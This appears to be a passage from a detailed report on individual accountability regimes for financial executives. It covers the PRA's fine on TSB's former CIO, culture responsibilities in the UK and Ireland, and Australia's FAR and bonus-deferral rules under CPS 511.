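On 4 April 2018, SABIS asked its four critical subcontractors for written confirmations. Three had replied by the time it sent him a letter about its readiness the next day. Some tests were unfinished, but SABIS felt "comfortable" that they would reveal no cause for concern. The fourth confirmation arrived on 10 April. Almost all these assurances came with caveats about outstanding tasks or tests. The PRA considered the assurances partly statements of good intention rather than evidence that the work was complete.

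The PRA's findings imply several questions that Abarca should have asked:

- Had SABIS checked the subcontractors' statements, or had it just collected them?
- Which tests and tasks were outstanding, and what happened when they were finished?
- How well did SABIS control its subcontractors' work?
- Why should TSB expect SABIS to run the whole bank reliably after the problems with the services already moved?

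He had time to ask for an updated letter. SABIS finished the remaining tests on 17 April, and the final decision to migrate came the next day.

On 17 April, Abarca signed a statement for the board. In it, he told the directors that SABIS was prepared and had confirmed that it "will have performed" the obligations due before the migration. He added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." TSB had put the letter from SABIS, which mentioned unfinished tests, in an online data room but left it out of the 972-page memorandum the directors received. They relied on Abarca's word.

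TSB migrated on the weekend of 20 to 22 April, after which it could not practically return to the Lloyds system. The data moved successfully, but online, mobile, telephone and branch banking all failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB did not return to normal until December. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress, and regulators fined it £48.65 million in December 2022, according to the Bank of England.

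The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for a chief information officer in his position. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless, or that he had broken the rules deliberately. It calculated his fine in five steps:

| Step | PRA's reasoning | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove any gain | No evidence that he profited from the breach | £0 |
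| 2. Seriousness | 15% of his income of £777,356.86 in the 2017–18 tax year | £116,600 |
| 3. Aggravating and mitigating factors | Co-operation and a clean record did not justify a reduction | £116,600 |
| 4. Deterrence | No increase needed | £116,600 |
| 5. Early settlement | 30% discount | £81,620 |

After the discount, he paid about 10.5% of a year's income, or less than six weeks' gross pay.

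The case shows that the PRA expects a manager to test a supplier's assurance before passing it on, even when the supplier belongs to the same group. The contract complied with the outsourcing rules, and the manager in this case was supported by an elaborate system of governance, including external consultants who wrote more than 40 reports, but this was not enough.

Abarca settled, so no tribunal examined the PRA's reasoning. The PRA also did not have to prove that better questions would have prevented the failure. The immediate causes were faults in configuration, capacity and coding, and the PRA found only that his failings had contributed to the disruption. If he had asked all the right questions, he might still have received confident answers and gone ahead with the migration that weekend. TSB's customers would then have suffered the same disruption, but he would have had a much better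 defence.

### Answering for other people's misconduct

Because Abarca himself dealt with SABIS and signed the statement to the board, his case shows little about when a manager must answer for staff who break the rules.

In the 2015 debate, Lord Lawson, a former chancellor who had also sat on the Commission, compared senior bankers to a naval captain whose ship runs onto the rocks and who cannot defend himself at a court martial by saying that the boatswain was at the wheel. The law Parliament passed is milder, because a regulator must show what the manager should have done about the subordinate. In conduct-rule cases, the FCA also promises not to discipline managers for the acts of others if they delegated and supervised appropriately. It has not extended that promise to the duty of responsibility, but that duty already requires proof that the manager failed to take reasonable steps.

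How closely a manager must supervise remains unclear, even after two other cases from Wyelands, a small bank that began winding down in March 2020. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) fined its former chief executive, Iain Hunter, £118,808, and he agreed not to work in regulated finance again, according to the PRA's *Final notice from PRA to Iain Mark Hunter*. But A&O Shearman's *Former Chief Executive of bank fined for failing to take "reasonable steps"* (2024) notes that he had been closely involved in negotiating the transactions at issue, and had at different times done some or all of the work of chief executive, head of risk and head of finance. The PRA also took action against a non-executive director, Mr Hambro, partly because he had not made inquiries he should have made, according to the Bank of England's *PRA takes action against former notified non-executive director of Wyelands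 Bank Plc*, but that case was about his own lack of skill, care and diligence.

A harder case would resemble the one at UBS, where five internal audits missed the traders' rigging of LIBOR. An executive in that position today could argue that it was reasonable to trust the auditors. The regulator could reply that a competent head of an investment bank would have asked who submitted the rates and whether those people stood to gain from them. Neither the TSB case nor the Wyelands cases show which argument would succeed.

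## Making a named executive responsible for the firm's culture

The TSB and Wyelands cases concerned a supplier and a set of transactions, which an investigator can trace through letters and minutes. British banks must also name someone to be responsible for the firm's culture, which gives an investigator much less evidence to follow.

The PRA's rulebook splits culture into two prescribed responsibilities. PR I is for "leading the development of the firm's culture" by "the governing body as a ...", and a bank must give it to a non-executive, normally the chair of the board. PR H is for "overseeing the adoption of the firm's culture" in the firm's day-to-day management, and it usually goes to the chief executive. In its guidance on the regime, *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026), the PRA accepts that culture is a collective matter for the board but wants the chair and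 the chief executive to lead. A large banking group may give these responsibilities to its group chair and group chief executive instead of naming a pair at each bank.

A bank can't give either responsibility to someone who holds SMF18, the function for areas that no other senior manager covers. That probably rules out most heads of personnel, who might otherwise be the obvious choice.

Credit unions, banks with assets of £250 million or less, British branches of overseas banks and firms that only the FCA regulates don't have to allocate either responsibility. The FCA's own list, in the October 2025 version of *SYSC 24 Senior managers and certification regime*, has 21 responsibilities. None is for culture, which is a little odd, since the FCA is the conduct regulator and the prudential regulator's list includes it. The closest are pay policy, training in the conduct rules and acting as the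 whistleblowers' champion.

### Ireland and Australia

Ireland copied the two British responsibilities almost word for word. In the Central Bank of Ireland's *Senior Executive Accountability Regime Regulations* (2024), PR4 covers leading the board's development of the firm's culture, and PR5 covers overseeing its adoption in the firm's "day-to-day operation". Both add "matters relating to diversity and inclusion" to the British wording. Since July 2025, firms have had to assign PR4 to a non-executive. They can choose who holds PR5, but the Central Bank of Ireland's *Guidance on the Individual Accountability Framework* (2023) tells them to pick the most senior person responsible for the area. For culture, that is presumably the chief executive.

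An earlier Irish draft, the March 2023 text in Better Regulation's *General Prescribed Responsibilities* (2023), also made the holder of PR4 responsible for conduct and for effective policies on conflicts of interest. An investigator can check whether a firm has a working conflicts policy, so the draft would have given the regulator something definite to enforce, but the final version dropped the conflicts requirement. Ireland does have a separate responsibility, PR3, for embedding the conduct standards throughout the firm, which is somewhat easier to check than culture.

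Australia addresses culture through general duties. According to ASIC and APRA's *Financial Accountability Regime* (2026), a guide by the country's conduct and prudential regulators, one of the regime's aims is to improve the "operating culture" of financial firms. Accountable persons must take reasonable steps, act with integrity and care, and deal openly with the regulators. The specific responsibilities prescribed in the minister's rules include managing human resources but don't appear to include culture. An Australian regulator who blamed an executive for a bad culture would therefore have to argue that the culture threatened the firm's standing or led to a breach, and that the executive could reasonably have done something about it.

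### What the holder could fail to do

In the invented bank with the sales target for repayment insurance, the chief executive cut off the head of compliance for questioning the target. Suppose the chief executive holds PR H.

A bad culture is not usually a breach in itself, so a case under the duty of responsibility would need another breach by the bank. The bonus scheme may well be one, because the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, has to be reflected in a firm's leadership and people policies, "including incentives at all levels". But the head of retail set the target, so she is the obvious person to pursue. To hold the chief executive accountable through the responsibility for culture, a regulator would need to identify something that a competent person with that responsibility would have done and the chief executive didn't.

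The Investment Association's *Culture* (2025), a guide from the trade body for British fund managers, lists staff surveys, quarterly sentiment checks and periodic culture audits as ways to monitor culture. Suppose a survey finds that 74% of the bank's staff say they could raise a concern without harming their careers, but only 38% of staff in the north-western branches do. A chief executive who saw the branch figure and did nothing would have to explain why. One who saw only the 74% might still be at fault for never asking how the branches differed. A good score is weak evidence of a good culture, because staff who are afraid to speak up may not trust the survey either.

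Speak-up data have a similar problem. If the number of internal reports falls from 60 a year to 25, staff may have less to complain about, or they may be less willing to complain. The regulator would learn more by following individual reports to see how long the bank took to answer, whether the person who made the report still works there, and whether she has been promoted since.

Decisions about pay and promotion are probably the best evidence. In *Culture*, a chapter of its guidance for boards, the PRA expects them to use incentives, including pay, to encourage the behaviour they want and "where necessary require" it. If the chief executive saw that the manager of the north-western branches had the bank's best sales and its worst survey results, and promoted him three months later, the regulator has a dated, signed decision to examine. The chief executive can reply, perhaps correctly, that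 the manager was the best candidate on other grounds, but someone should have written down at the time why the survey results didn't count against him.

That leaves the warning from the head of compliance. An email would have made it the easiest part of the case to prove, but he raised it in a meeting, and the minutes might show only that the committee discussed sales targets. The regulator would then need witnesses, most of whom still work for the chief executive.

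The PRA describes two hypothetical enforcement cases that are nearly about culture. In the first, a bank's chair and other non-executives have serious concerns about an overly dominant chief executive, but the board never discusses or records them and nobody tells the supervisors. The PRA might then act against the non-executives. In the second, executives give the board misleading information about a riskier lending strategy while the chief executive suppresses any doubts about it. In both cases, people withheld specific information from those who needed it, which is much easier to prove than a general failure to build a good culture.

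In the Central Bank of Ireland's guidance, the reasonable steps for an executive include making sure that the people they delegate work to know the firm's culture and values and how to escalate a concern. An executive could prove this with a training record, but that would be very weak evidence that anyone dares to use the escalation procedure.

A case about culture in general would probably fail because there is no agreed standard for judging the executive's conduct. Competent chief executives disagree about how to change the behaviour of 20,000 people and how long it should take. By contrast, the PRA could list the questions that Carlos Abarca should have asked about SABIS, because most of them would be accepted by any competent technology executive. An executive who took on the responsibility two years ago can also say, often truthfully, that the behaviour was there before.

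It is unclear whether any regulator has ever sanctioned someone for failing in a culture responsibility. The best-known cases against individuals rest on narrower grounds. For example, regulators fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, for his own attempt to identify a whistleblower. Few such culture cases are likely, because the person who holds the culture responsibility, PR H, usually runs the whole bank, and a regulator with good evidence of a specific failure can generally use the ordinary conduct rules instead.

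### Someone for supervisors to press

The better argument for making one executive responsible for culture is that supervisors can then press that person about it, as they can about customer refunds. A supervisor who learns that branch staff are afraid to speak up can ask the chief executive what he will do about it, then check six months later whether he did it.

An executive's statement of responsibilities can make her responsibility for culture more specific. The PRA expects a bank to describe the main tasks within some prescribed responsibilities, in a suggested maximum of 300 words each, and it objects to statements that read like generic job descriptions. It also generally expects banks to add material or urgent actions that follow from an in-depth supervisory review. So if a review found that branch staff feared retaliation, the bank might have to record that a named executive was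 responsible for fixing this. The task would still be vague, but an investigator could later compare it with what the executive did.

The usual objection is that a named owner will produce whatever can be shown to a supervisor, such as a values statement, posters in the lifts, a training module and a dashboard. The Anti-Fraud Collaboration's *Assessing Corporate Culture* (2020), American advice for companies in general, recommends both deciding who owns culture and collecting a variety of measures in a dashboard. Neither recommendation is foolish, and a dashboard could well be how the chief executive first notices the 38%. The problem is that a branch manager who knows his survey score will reach the chief executive can raise it by letting his staff know which answers he would like, without treating them any better.

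*The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms*, an academic analysis of the regime's effect on organisational culture, describes the regime as promising for supervisors but warns against relying too heavily on tick-box measurement. It also warns that firms may come to treat a sound culture and compliance with the regime as the same thing. A bank could then have all its certificates and training records in order while its branches kept selling insurance to people who couldn't claim on it.

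The second half of the objection is that business heads will think culture is now somebody else's job. This would be a serious problem if banks could appoint a head of culture with no power over pay or sales targets. The British rules largely prevent this, since PR H normally goes to the chief executive, to whom the business heads report. The head of retail also remains responsible for what her own staff do, and she could not defend herself by pointing to the chief executive's statement. But a chief executive can delegate most of the work to the personnel department, and the business heads may then decide that culture is not their job. A supervisor could test for this fairly easily by asking the head of retail, rather than the chief executive, what she has changed since the last survey.

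### Bullying and harassment

British managers now have a more definite duty concerning serious bullying, harassment and violence towards colleagues, which the FCA calls non-financial misconduct. On 1 September 2026 the FCA widened its conduct rules at about 37,000 firms outside banking to cover this behaviour. Until then the rules at these firms had applied only to behaviour connected with their financial business, so someone who bullied a junior colleague could argue that the rules did not apply. The conduct rules for bank staff were already wide enough to cover such behaviour, so banks mainly gained guidance on how to apply them.

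The test is close to the definition of harassment in British equality law. It covers unwanted conduct that violates a colleague's dignity or creates an intimidating, hostile or humiliating environment. Unlike the equality law definition, it does not require the conduct to relate to the victim's sex, race or another protected characteristic, so a manager who humiliates all staff can still break the rules.

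Under the guidance, a manager who knew or should have known about harassment and failed to take reasonable steps to protect staff may have broken the rule that requires due skill, care and diligence. That rule applies to managers well below senior manager level. How much the FCA expects of them depends on their knowledge and authority.

Suppose two junior traders tell the head of a trading floor in October 2026 that their desk manager screams at them and has thrown a phone at one of them. She replies that he brings in a fifth of the floor's revenue, and she does nothing. The FCA can identify the complaint, its date, the person who received it and what she could have done, such as separating him from the juniors and starting an investigation. A case against the chief executive under PR H would be much harder to prove if the head of the floor never passed the complaint on. The regulator would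 have to show that a competent chief executive would have had some way of hearing about it.

According to the FCA, some further guidance on reporting breaches and on senior managers' duty to disclose information to the regulators took effect on the same day. If the firm formally disciplines the desk manager, his next employer should learn of it from his reference. That prospect may deter him more than the remote possibility of a fine.

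The conduct rules still do not cover behaviour in private life, though a firm may have to consider it when judging whether someone is fit and proper. *The senior managers and certification regime in financial firms* lists enforcement aimed at private misconduct among the regime's more obvious risks. The FCA has tried to limit that risk by telling firms they need not monitor employees' private lives.

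The FCA says it regulates bullying because staff who are afraid of a colleague are less likely to challenge bad decisions or report other wrongdoing. That is plausible, and the desk manager's juniors would probably hesitate to query his trades. But the new rules would have done little for the borrowers with useless insurance, since the branch staff who sold it to them may have treated each other well.

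## Australia's regime for banks and its extension to insurers and pension funds

Australia's first accountability regime followed a dispute over whether the country needed a public inquiry into its banks. By 2016, journalists had exposed bad financial advice at several large banks and accused one bank's insurance arm of unfairly refusing life insurance claims. The Labor opposition wanted a royal commission, which the conservative government resisted. Instead, a committee of the House of Representatives began regularly questioning the chief executives of the four largest banks. In November 2016 it recommended that financial firms publish the names of the senior executives responsible for any significant breach and the consequences they faced. The government announced the Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR) in its May 2017 budget.

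BEAR covered the four largest banks from July 2018 and the rest a year later. Each bank had to make accountable persons, meaning its directors and most senior executives, responsible for every part of its business and register them with the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA). It also had to file a statement of each person's responsibilities and a map showing how those responsibilities fitted together. Accountable persons had to act honestly and carefully, deal openly with APRA, and take reasonable steps to prevent harm to the bank's prudential standing or reputation, which roughly means its soundness and others' confidence in it. The bank had to defer part of their bonuses and reduce the bonuses of anyone who failed in these duties.

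That last duty did little for customers. Suppose a bank with a yearly profit of A$6 billion keeps charging 3,000 dead customers A$700 each for financial advice. The A$2.1 million it wrongly takes is too little to make anyone doubt that it can repay its depositors. APRA could argue that the scandal hurt the bank's prudential reputation, but the executive could plausibly dispute that. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the conduct regulator, would be more concerned with the harm to customers, but it had no role under BEAR. BEAR did not apply at all to an independent pension fund that did the same thing.

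### From the Hayne report to the FAR

In December 2017 the government gave in and set up a royal commission under Kenneth Hayne, a retired High Court judge. Its hearings revealed that financial firms had charged fees to dead people. The Australian Treasury's *Financial Accountability Regime Bill 2021 Exposure Draft Explanatory Materials* (2021) list five of Hayne's recommendations that led to the new law. Two would extend rules modelled on BEAR to pension trustees and insurers. Two would have APRA and ASIC run the regime together, first for banks and then for everyone else. The fifth would oblige banks and their accountable persons to be as open with ASIC as with APRA. Hayne also wanted each bank to make someone accountable for its products at every stage, from design to compensating customers.

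The government accepted the five recommendations on 4 February 2019, but Parliament did not pass the FAR until September 2023. In 2020 the government postponed its Hayne legislation because of the pandemic. The bill it introduced in October 2021 lapsed when Parliament dissolved for the May 2022 election, which the government lost. The new Labor government introduced its own version in September 2022, had trouble getting it through the Senate, and introduced another in March 2023. The Australian Treasury had planned for banks to join from July 2022 and insurers and pension trustees from July 2023. Both groups joined about 20 months late, and BEAR, with its gaps, stayed in force for banks until they joined.

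### Four sets of obligations

The FAR puts four sets of obligations on a firm:

- Accountability obligations: conduct the business with honesty, integrity and care, be open with the regulators, and take reasonable steps to protect the firm's prudential standing and to see that its accountable persons meet their own duties.
- Key personnel obligations: make sure that accountable persons between them cover every part of the business, and that each is registered and not disqualified.
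- Deferred pay obligations: hold back part of each accountable person's bonus for several years, and cut the bonus in proportion to any failure.
- Notification obligations: tell the regulators about breaches, departures and changes in who is responsible for what.

Accountable persons themselves have only accountability obligations. The most important addition since BEAR is the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent material breaches of listed laws, including the consumer credit and financial services laws. In the invented case of the dead customers, a regulator could now ask whether charging them was a material breach of financial services law, and what the executive in charge of advice had done to prevent it, without having to argue about the bank's soundness.

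The firm's obligations extend to its significant subsidiaries. ASIC and APRA explain that customers often associate a subsidiary's products with the parent's brand, so misconduct at the subsidiary can damage the parent too. A bank therefore can't put its advice business in a separate company and leave it without an accountable person.

| | BEAR | FAR |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Banks | Banks, insurers and pension trustees |
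| Regulator | APRA | APRA and ASIC |
| What an accountable person must take reasonable steps to prevent | Harm to the bank's prudential standing or reputation | The same harm at any covered firm, and material breaches of listed laws |
| Whom an accountable person must deal with openly | APRA | APRA and ASIC |
| Who files statements and maps | All banks | Firms above a size threshold |

The regime still excludes many licensed firms because it covers only those whose main regulator is APRA. A financial adviser or mortgage lender that holds only an ASIC licence has no accountable persons unless it belongs to the same corporate group as a covered firm.

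### Who is an accountable person

Someone can become an accountable person in two ways. The first is a general test in the Act, which covers anyone whose position gives them "actual or effective senior executive responsibility" for managing or controlling the firm, or a significant part of its operations. The second is a list of particular positions and responsibilities in rules made by the minister. The Australian Treasury expected accountable persons to be mainly directors, the chief executive and the executives who report directly to the chief executive.

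The word "effective" lets a regulator look past job titles. The position can also be in a parent company. If a parent in Toronto owned an Australian bank, and the parent's head of consumer banking in practice ran the bank's branches, she would probably be an accountable person. A foreign bank that operates through an Australian branch has to apply the regime only to that branch.

ASIC and APRA decline to say how many accountable persons a firm should have. They warn that registering a large number of less senior people may dilute accountability, and that naming only a few may concentrate it on the wrong people if those few don't really control everything.

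Neither regulator assesses a candidate's suitability or approves the appointment. The firm declares that the candidate is suitable, normally through the chair of the relevant board committee, and registration takes effect 21 days after a complete application. The regulators can ask for more information, which restarts the 21 days. Someone filling an unexpected vacancy can work unregistered for 90 days. Britain's plan to replace approval with notification for some senior posts would work in much the same way. After an appointment, the Australian regulators can direct a firm to move a responsibility from one accountable person to another.

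### Statements, maps and the size threshold

Australia's accountability statements and maps correspond to Britain's statements of responsibilities and responsibilities maps. Each accountable person must sign their own statement, and the regulators expect that person to have been closely involved in writing it. The regulators supply a template for statements but not for maps.

Under the FAR, only larger firms have to file these documents. The threshold is A$20 billion in assets for a bank, A$10 billion for a general or life insurer, A$3 billion for a private health insurer and A$30 billion for a pension trustee. If one firm in a group exceeds its threshold, every FAR-regulated firm in the group must file. Smaller firms still have to divide responsibility for their whole business among accountable persons, and the regulators encourage them to record who is responsible for what.

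A larger firm must send in a new version within 30 days of any material change, and the firm decides what is material. ASIC and APRA give the example of rewording an executive's duty in a statement from "ensure" to "oversight" of some activity. This matters because an executive who only oversees the testing of a new computer system can blame the person who was meant to ensure it was done. Renaming a business unit would probably not be material.

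Firms of every size must report within 30 days when an accountable person leaves, or when they dismiss or suspend an accountable person, or cut their pay, for failing in their duties. They must also report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the firm or an accountable person has breached an accountability obligation. These reports give the regulators a record of how firms punish their own executives, provided that firms are willing to classify a failure as a breach.

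### How APRA and ASIC share the work

Firms send their information once, through a portal that both regulators can read. Each regulator can investigate and go to court on its own, but they must agree before they disqualify anyone or give a firm a direction. This protects executives from conflicting demands. It could also slow down a case like that of the dead customers, where ASIC might want to disqualify the executive while APRA sees no threat to the bank.

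ASIC can act only if the firm holds one of its financial services or credit licences. APRA is the only regulator for firms without one, including some private health insurers.

### The dispute over fining individuals

In January 2020 the Treasury itself proposed fining executives, which none of the five recommendations in its list had called for. A court could have fined an accountable person who breached their obligations up to A$1.05 million or three times what they gained from the breach, whichever was greater. The Treasury had dropped the proposal by the time it published the 2021 draft. The draft kept heavy penalties for firms, of up to 10% of annual turnover, capped at 2.5 million penalty units (then worth A$555 million). For individuals, it relied on bonus cuts and disqualification.

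Consumer groups and the Greens, whose votes Labor could use in the Senate, tried to restore the fines. They failed, so the only civil penalty for individuals is the one for helping the firm break its obligations.

That exception is narrow because an accessory generally has to know the facts that make up the breach. An executive who never asked about the dead customers would therefore be safe from a fine. The four former UBS executives had the same defence. The FAR removes it for bonus cuts and disqualification, because reasonable steps include finding problems, but keeps it for fines.

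One argument against fining individuals is that other sanctions can be more severe. If an executive has A$1.5 million in deferred bonuses and her bank cancels half, she loses A$750,000, whereas the British regulator fined Carlos Abarca £81,620 over the TSB migration. Careless directors and officers can already face civil penalties under Australian company law. Opponents also argued that the risk of personal fines would deter capable people from taking these jobs and make those who took them excessively cautious.

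The company law argument is weaker than it looks, because the duty of care it relies on is owed to the company. A regulator can argue that an executive harmed the company by exposing it to penalties, but that is an indirect way to punish someone for what happened to customers. The point about bonuses is better, though it doesn't apply to an executive who was never paid one. The Act requires the cut to be proportionate, but the firm makes the first judgment of whether its executive failed and how badly, and it may be reluctant to admit a failure while customers are suing it over the same events.

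That leaves disqualification, which is a severe penalty for a 45-year-old executive, almost no penalty for one about to retire, and too harsh for many failures. A fine would give the regulators an intermediate penalty that did not depend on the firm's cooperation.

Fining individuals would be slow, however, because in Australia only a court can impose a civil penalty, and a firm's executives could contest every fine at length. Regulators can disqualify someone without going to court.

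### The 2026 simplification

The government promised in its May 2026 budget to cut the regime's paperwork. In June, APRA (2026) announced three changes that it and ASIC would make themselves, affecting about 4,500 accountable people. Two of the changes are now final and took effect on 13 November 2026, earlier than the regulators had planned, according to Martin (2026) in *APRA and ASIC scrap two FAR reporting requirements*.

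The first of the final changes abolishes key functions, which were activities listed by the regulators, such as scam management. A firm had to record in the official register which accountable person was in charge of each. APRA's *Consultation on streamlining FAR administration* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that key functions were useful context but not necessary for working out who was accountable. That is true if the accountability statements are good. But if three executives each handle part of a bank's response to scams, a supervisor now has to compare their statements, whereas the register used to give her a quick place to start.

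The second change is that maps no longer have to show who reports to each accountable person, only whom that person reports to. The regulators estimate that this will at least halve the number of map updates. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *APRA and ASIC announce welcome reforms to the Financial Accountability Regime*, changes among direct reports were one of the most frequent reasons for an update at large groups, and often didn't affect who was accountable. The drawback is that an investigator tracing a failure up the hierarchy will have to ask the firm who worked for whom at the time.

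The third change would have raised the threshold for notifying the regulators of changes in accountability. It was in neither the consultation that opened at the end of August nor the final package. Some respondents asked for clearer thresholds anyway. Martin reports that the regulators set those requests aside for now but said they might draw on them in later changes to the rules or the law. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) cites the time and cost of firms' internal reviews under the FAR and wants the regulators to go further, with Britain's April 2026 reforms as a guide.

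The Australian Government's *Whole-of-Government Regulatory Reform Agenda* proposes raising notification thresholds for small banks, ending reports of low-value breaches, and allowing more time to register accountable persons. Firms would also supply accountability statements and maps only when a regulator asked, instead of filing them routinely. These changes need legislation, on which the Treasury is to consult separately.

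Ending routine filing is the most significant of these proposals. A large bank now files its statements with the regulators before anyone knows what will go wrong, so it cannot later adjust them to suit its defence. If regulators ask for a statement only after a failure, they will depend on the bank to have kept an accurate, dated version from the time. The new law could deal with this cheaply by requiring firms to keep every signed version.

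## Pay tied to risk outcomes in Australia

Australian regulators can't fine an executive merely for failing to take reasonable steps, so the main financial penalty she faces is her employer cutting her bonus. The bank can cut a deferred bonus without a court order because it hasn't yet paid her the money.

Banks have three ways of cutting a bonus. An in-period adjustment reduces the bonus while the bank is still measuring the performance it rewards. Malus cancels a bonus that the bank has awarded but that has not yet vested, so doesn't yet belong to the executive. Clawback recovers a bonus she already has, and is the hardest to use because she may have spent the money and left, and the bank may have to sue her.

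### Two sets of deferral rules

The FAR requires every bank, insurer and pension trustee, whatever its size, to defer at least 40% of an accountable person's bonus for at least four years. ASIC and APRA note that the firm can't release that 40% in instalments during the four years. The four years normally start at the beginning of the year the bonus rewards, so an executive who receives the undeferred part at the end of that year waits about three more years for the rest. A firm can skip deferral if the deferred part would be less than A$50,000, which at 40% means a bonus below A$125,000.

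When an accountable person fails in her duties, the FAR requires a proportionate cut to her bonus. The cut can reduce the bonus to zero and can come from a different year's bonus, according to the Act on the Federal Register of Legislation. If the four-year deferral period ends while the firm thinks she has probably breached her duties, it must hold the money until it decides whether she did.

Larger firms must also follow the stricter terms in APRA's *Prudential Standard CPS 511 Remuneration* (2023), known as CPS 511.

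| Rule and person | Minimum share deferred | Minimum period | When the deferred part can vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAR, any accountable person | 40% | 4 years | All at the end of year 4 |
| CPS 511, chief executive | 60% | 6 years | Instalments from the end of year 4 |
| CPS 511, other senior managers and executive directors | 40% | 5 years | Instalments from the end of year 4 |
| CPS 511, other risk-takers paid A$1 million or more | 40% | 4 years | Instalments from the end of year 2 |

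These larger firms must be able to claw back bonuses from everyone in the CPS 511 rows for at least two years after a bonus is paid or vests, even if the person has left. Firms of every size must make all bonuses subject to malus. They must also take reasonable steps to cut bonuses after misconduct with serious results, a significant failure of risk management or compliance, a significant error in the figures behind the bonus, or significant harm to customers. Significant harm to customers can therefore lead to a cut even if the board never finds that the executive breached the FAR.

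CPS 511 also blocks some ways to avoid a pay cut. A firm can't insure an executive against losing her bonus, though it can cover her legal costs. She can't hedge her deferred shares against a fall in price, and none of her deferred pay vests while she is under investigation for one of the listed failures.

APRA's *Finalising a third tier in the banking framework* (2026) reduced the number of banks that face the stricter terms by raising the asset threshold for a "significant" bank from A$20 billion to A$30 billion, effective 1 July. Some respondents wanted a threshold of A$40 billion to A$60 billion. A bank with A$25 billion in assets must still file accountability statements under the FAR, but its chief executive now faces only the FAR's minimum deferral, unless APRA designates the bank as significant anyway.

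APRA had proposed that change in December 2025. Neither the change nor the governance proposals that APRA published in June 2026 altered the percentages and periods in CPS 511. The June proposals concern the separate standard on boards and routine reports on executives' fitness. But APRA says it will consider distinguishing more between banks of different sizes whenever it reopens a standard, so the pay rules could loosen further.

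### A bonus of A$3 million

In this example, a bank's board awards its chief executive A$3 million in variable pay for year 1. APRA's *Prudential practice guide CPG 511 Remuneration* (2026) gives a payment schedule for an A$1 million award, and the CPS 511 column below shows those amounts tripled. Each payment falls at the end of the year. In year 3 the bank suffers a serious risk failure, and the board halves the pay that hasn't vested.

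| | FAR minimum alone | CPS 511 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid at the end of year 1 | A$1.8m | A$1.2m |
| Deferred | A$1.2m | A$1.8m |
| Due at the end of year 4 | A$1.2m | A$0.6m |
| Due at the end of year 5 | None | A$0.6m |
| Due at the end of year 6 | None | A$0.6m |
| Lost when the board halves the unvested part | A$0.6m | A$0.9m |
| Kept | A$2.4m | A$2.1m |

She loses 20% of the award under the FAR alone and 30% under CPS 511. A large bank must follow both rules, and the CPS 511 schedule also satisfies the FAR. The bank could take more than A$0.9 million, because the A$1.2 million it paid her at the end of year 1 is still subject to clawback in year 3.

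The longer period matters more if the failure is discovered late. If it were discovered early in year 5, a chief executive under the FAR minimum would already have received the whole A$3 million. Under CPS 511, A$1.2 million would still be unvested, and the bank could claw back the A$0.6 million that vested at the end of year 4. The bank could claw back her last instalment until the end of year 8.

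Deferred awards accumulate, so a chief executive could lose more than the deferred part of a single award. If she is awarded A$3 million every year, she would have A$7.2 million deferred by the end of her fifth year under CPS 511, compared with A$3.6 million under the FAR minimum. If the board halved the A$7.2 million, she would lose more than a full year's bonus.

### Giving weight to more than profit

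Cutting bonuses after a failure does little to reward an executive who prevents one. CPS 511 therefore requires larger firms to give "material weight" to non-financial measures when they set each performance-related part of a bonus, so no part may depend entirely on profitability or the share price. Examples of non-financial measures include customer complaints, audit findings and progress in fixing weak controls.

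APRA's 2019 draft standard would have limited financial measures to 50% of the criteria for a bonus, according to *APRA remuneration standard*, from the Australian company directors' institute (AICD). The draft also proposed deferring chief executives' bonuses for up to seven years and allowing clawback for up to four years after vesting. Firms strongly opposed the 50% limit as too prescriptive, and APRA dropped it, as Banking Day's *Remuneration financial performance not enough* reports.

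Without a number, a board can give risk a weight that looks respectable but has little effect. For example, a A$3 million target bonus might depend 75% on profit and 25% on managing risk, with the profit part paying up to 150% of its target. An executive who earned the maximum for profit and nothing for risk would get A$3.375 million, which is more than the whole target bonus. APRA tells boards to check that strong financial results can't overshadow the other measures in this way.

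A bank could instead multiply the whole bonus by a risk score, so that a score of 50% halves it. This works better, as long as the score varies in ordinary years. APRA warns that a multiplier that boards use only after a significant failure is unlikely to meet its expectations. It also expects banks to assess executives on risks they can influence, which rules out judging the head of technology mainly on customer satisfaction with branches.

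### How boards have used their powers

Boards didn't use these powers well when the decision was left to them. In 2018 APRA examined executive pay at 12 large banks, insurers and pension funds. Its *Remuneration practices at large financial institutions* found weaknesses in how firms held executives accountable after poor risk outcomes and in the reasons they recorded for pay decisions. Practice fell short of APRA's existing guidance, according to Money Management's *APRA raps major instos over executive remuneration*.

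Boards did sometimes cut bonuses when a scandal was public. In August 2017, days after Australia's financial crime agency sued Commonwealth Bank over breaches of money-laundering law, the bank's board cut that year's short-term bonuses to zero for its chief executive, Ian Narev, and his executive team. A much larger individual cut came in 2025, when ANZ's board cancelled about A$13.5 million in bonuses for its former chief executive, Shayne Elliott, who sued the bank over the decision. Banks don't need a court's approval to withhold a bonus, but they may have to defend the decision if the executive sues.

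APRA looked again in 2023, as firms were preparing for CPS 511. The review covered 39 firms, according to Grant Thornton's *APRA CPS 511 pre-implementation review*. APRA's *Findings from CPS 511 pre-implementation review* reported "early signs of a step change", with boards more involved and risk measures used more in bonuses. But most firms were still designing their schemes, so the review couldn't show how boards would treat an executive after a failure. Gilbert + Tobin's *Pay matters APRA's CPS 511 remuneration review* notes that APRA also found firms did not understand well enough how their chosen non-financial measures would affect behaviour. Without that understanding, a board would find it hard to decide how much weight to give each measure.

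The first disclosures under CPS 511 offer better evidence. Guerdon Associates' *Bank, insurer and super fund APRA disclosures shed light on pay practices* (2026), an analysis by a pay consultancy, covers 28 large institutions:

| Group | Institutions that cut variable pay | Average cut, as a share of fixed pay |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 5 | 128% |
| Other senior managers | 13 | 11% |
| Highly paid risk-takers | 4 | 7% |
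| Other risk-takers | 5 | 2% |

Nearly half the institutions cut the pay of at least one senior manager below the chief executive, which is more than a token use of the power. On average, the cuts were proportionately largest for chief executives, but that average comes from only five institutions, and one very large cut could account for most of it.

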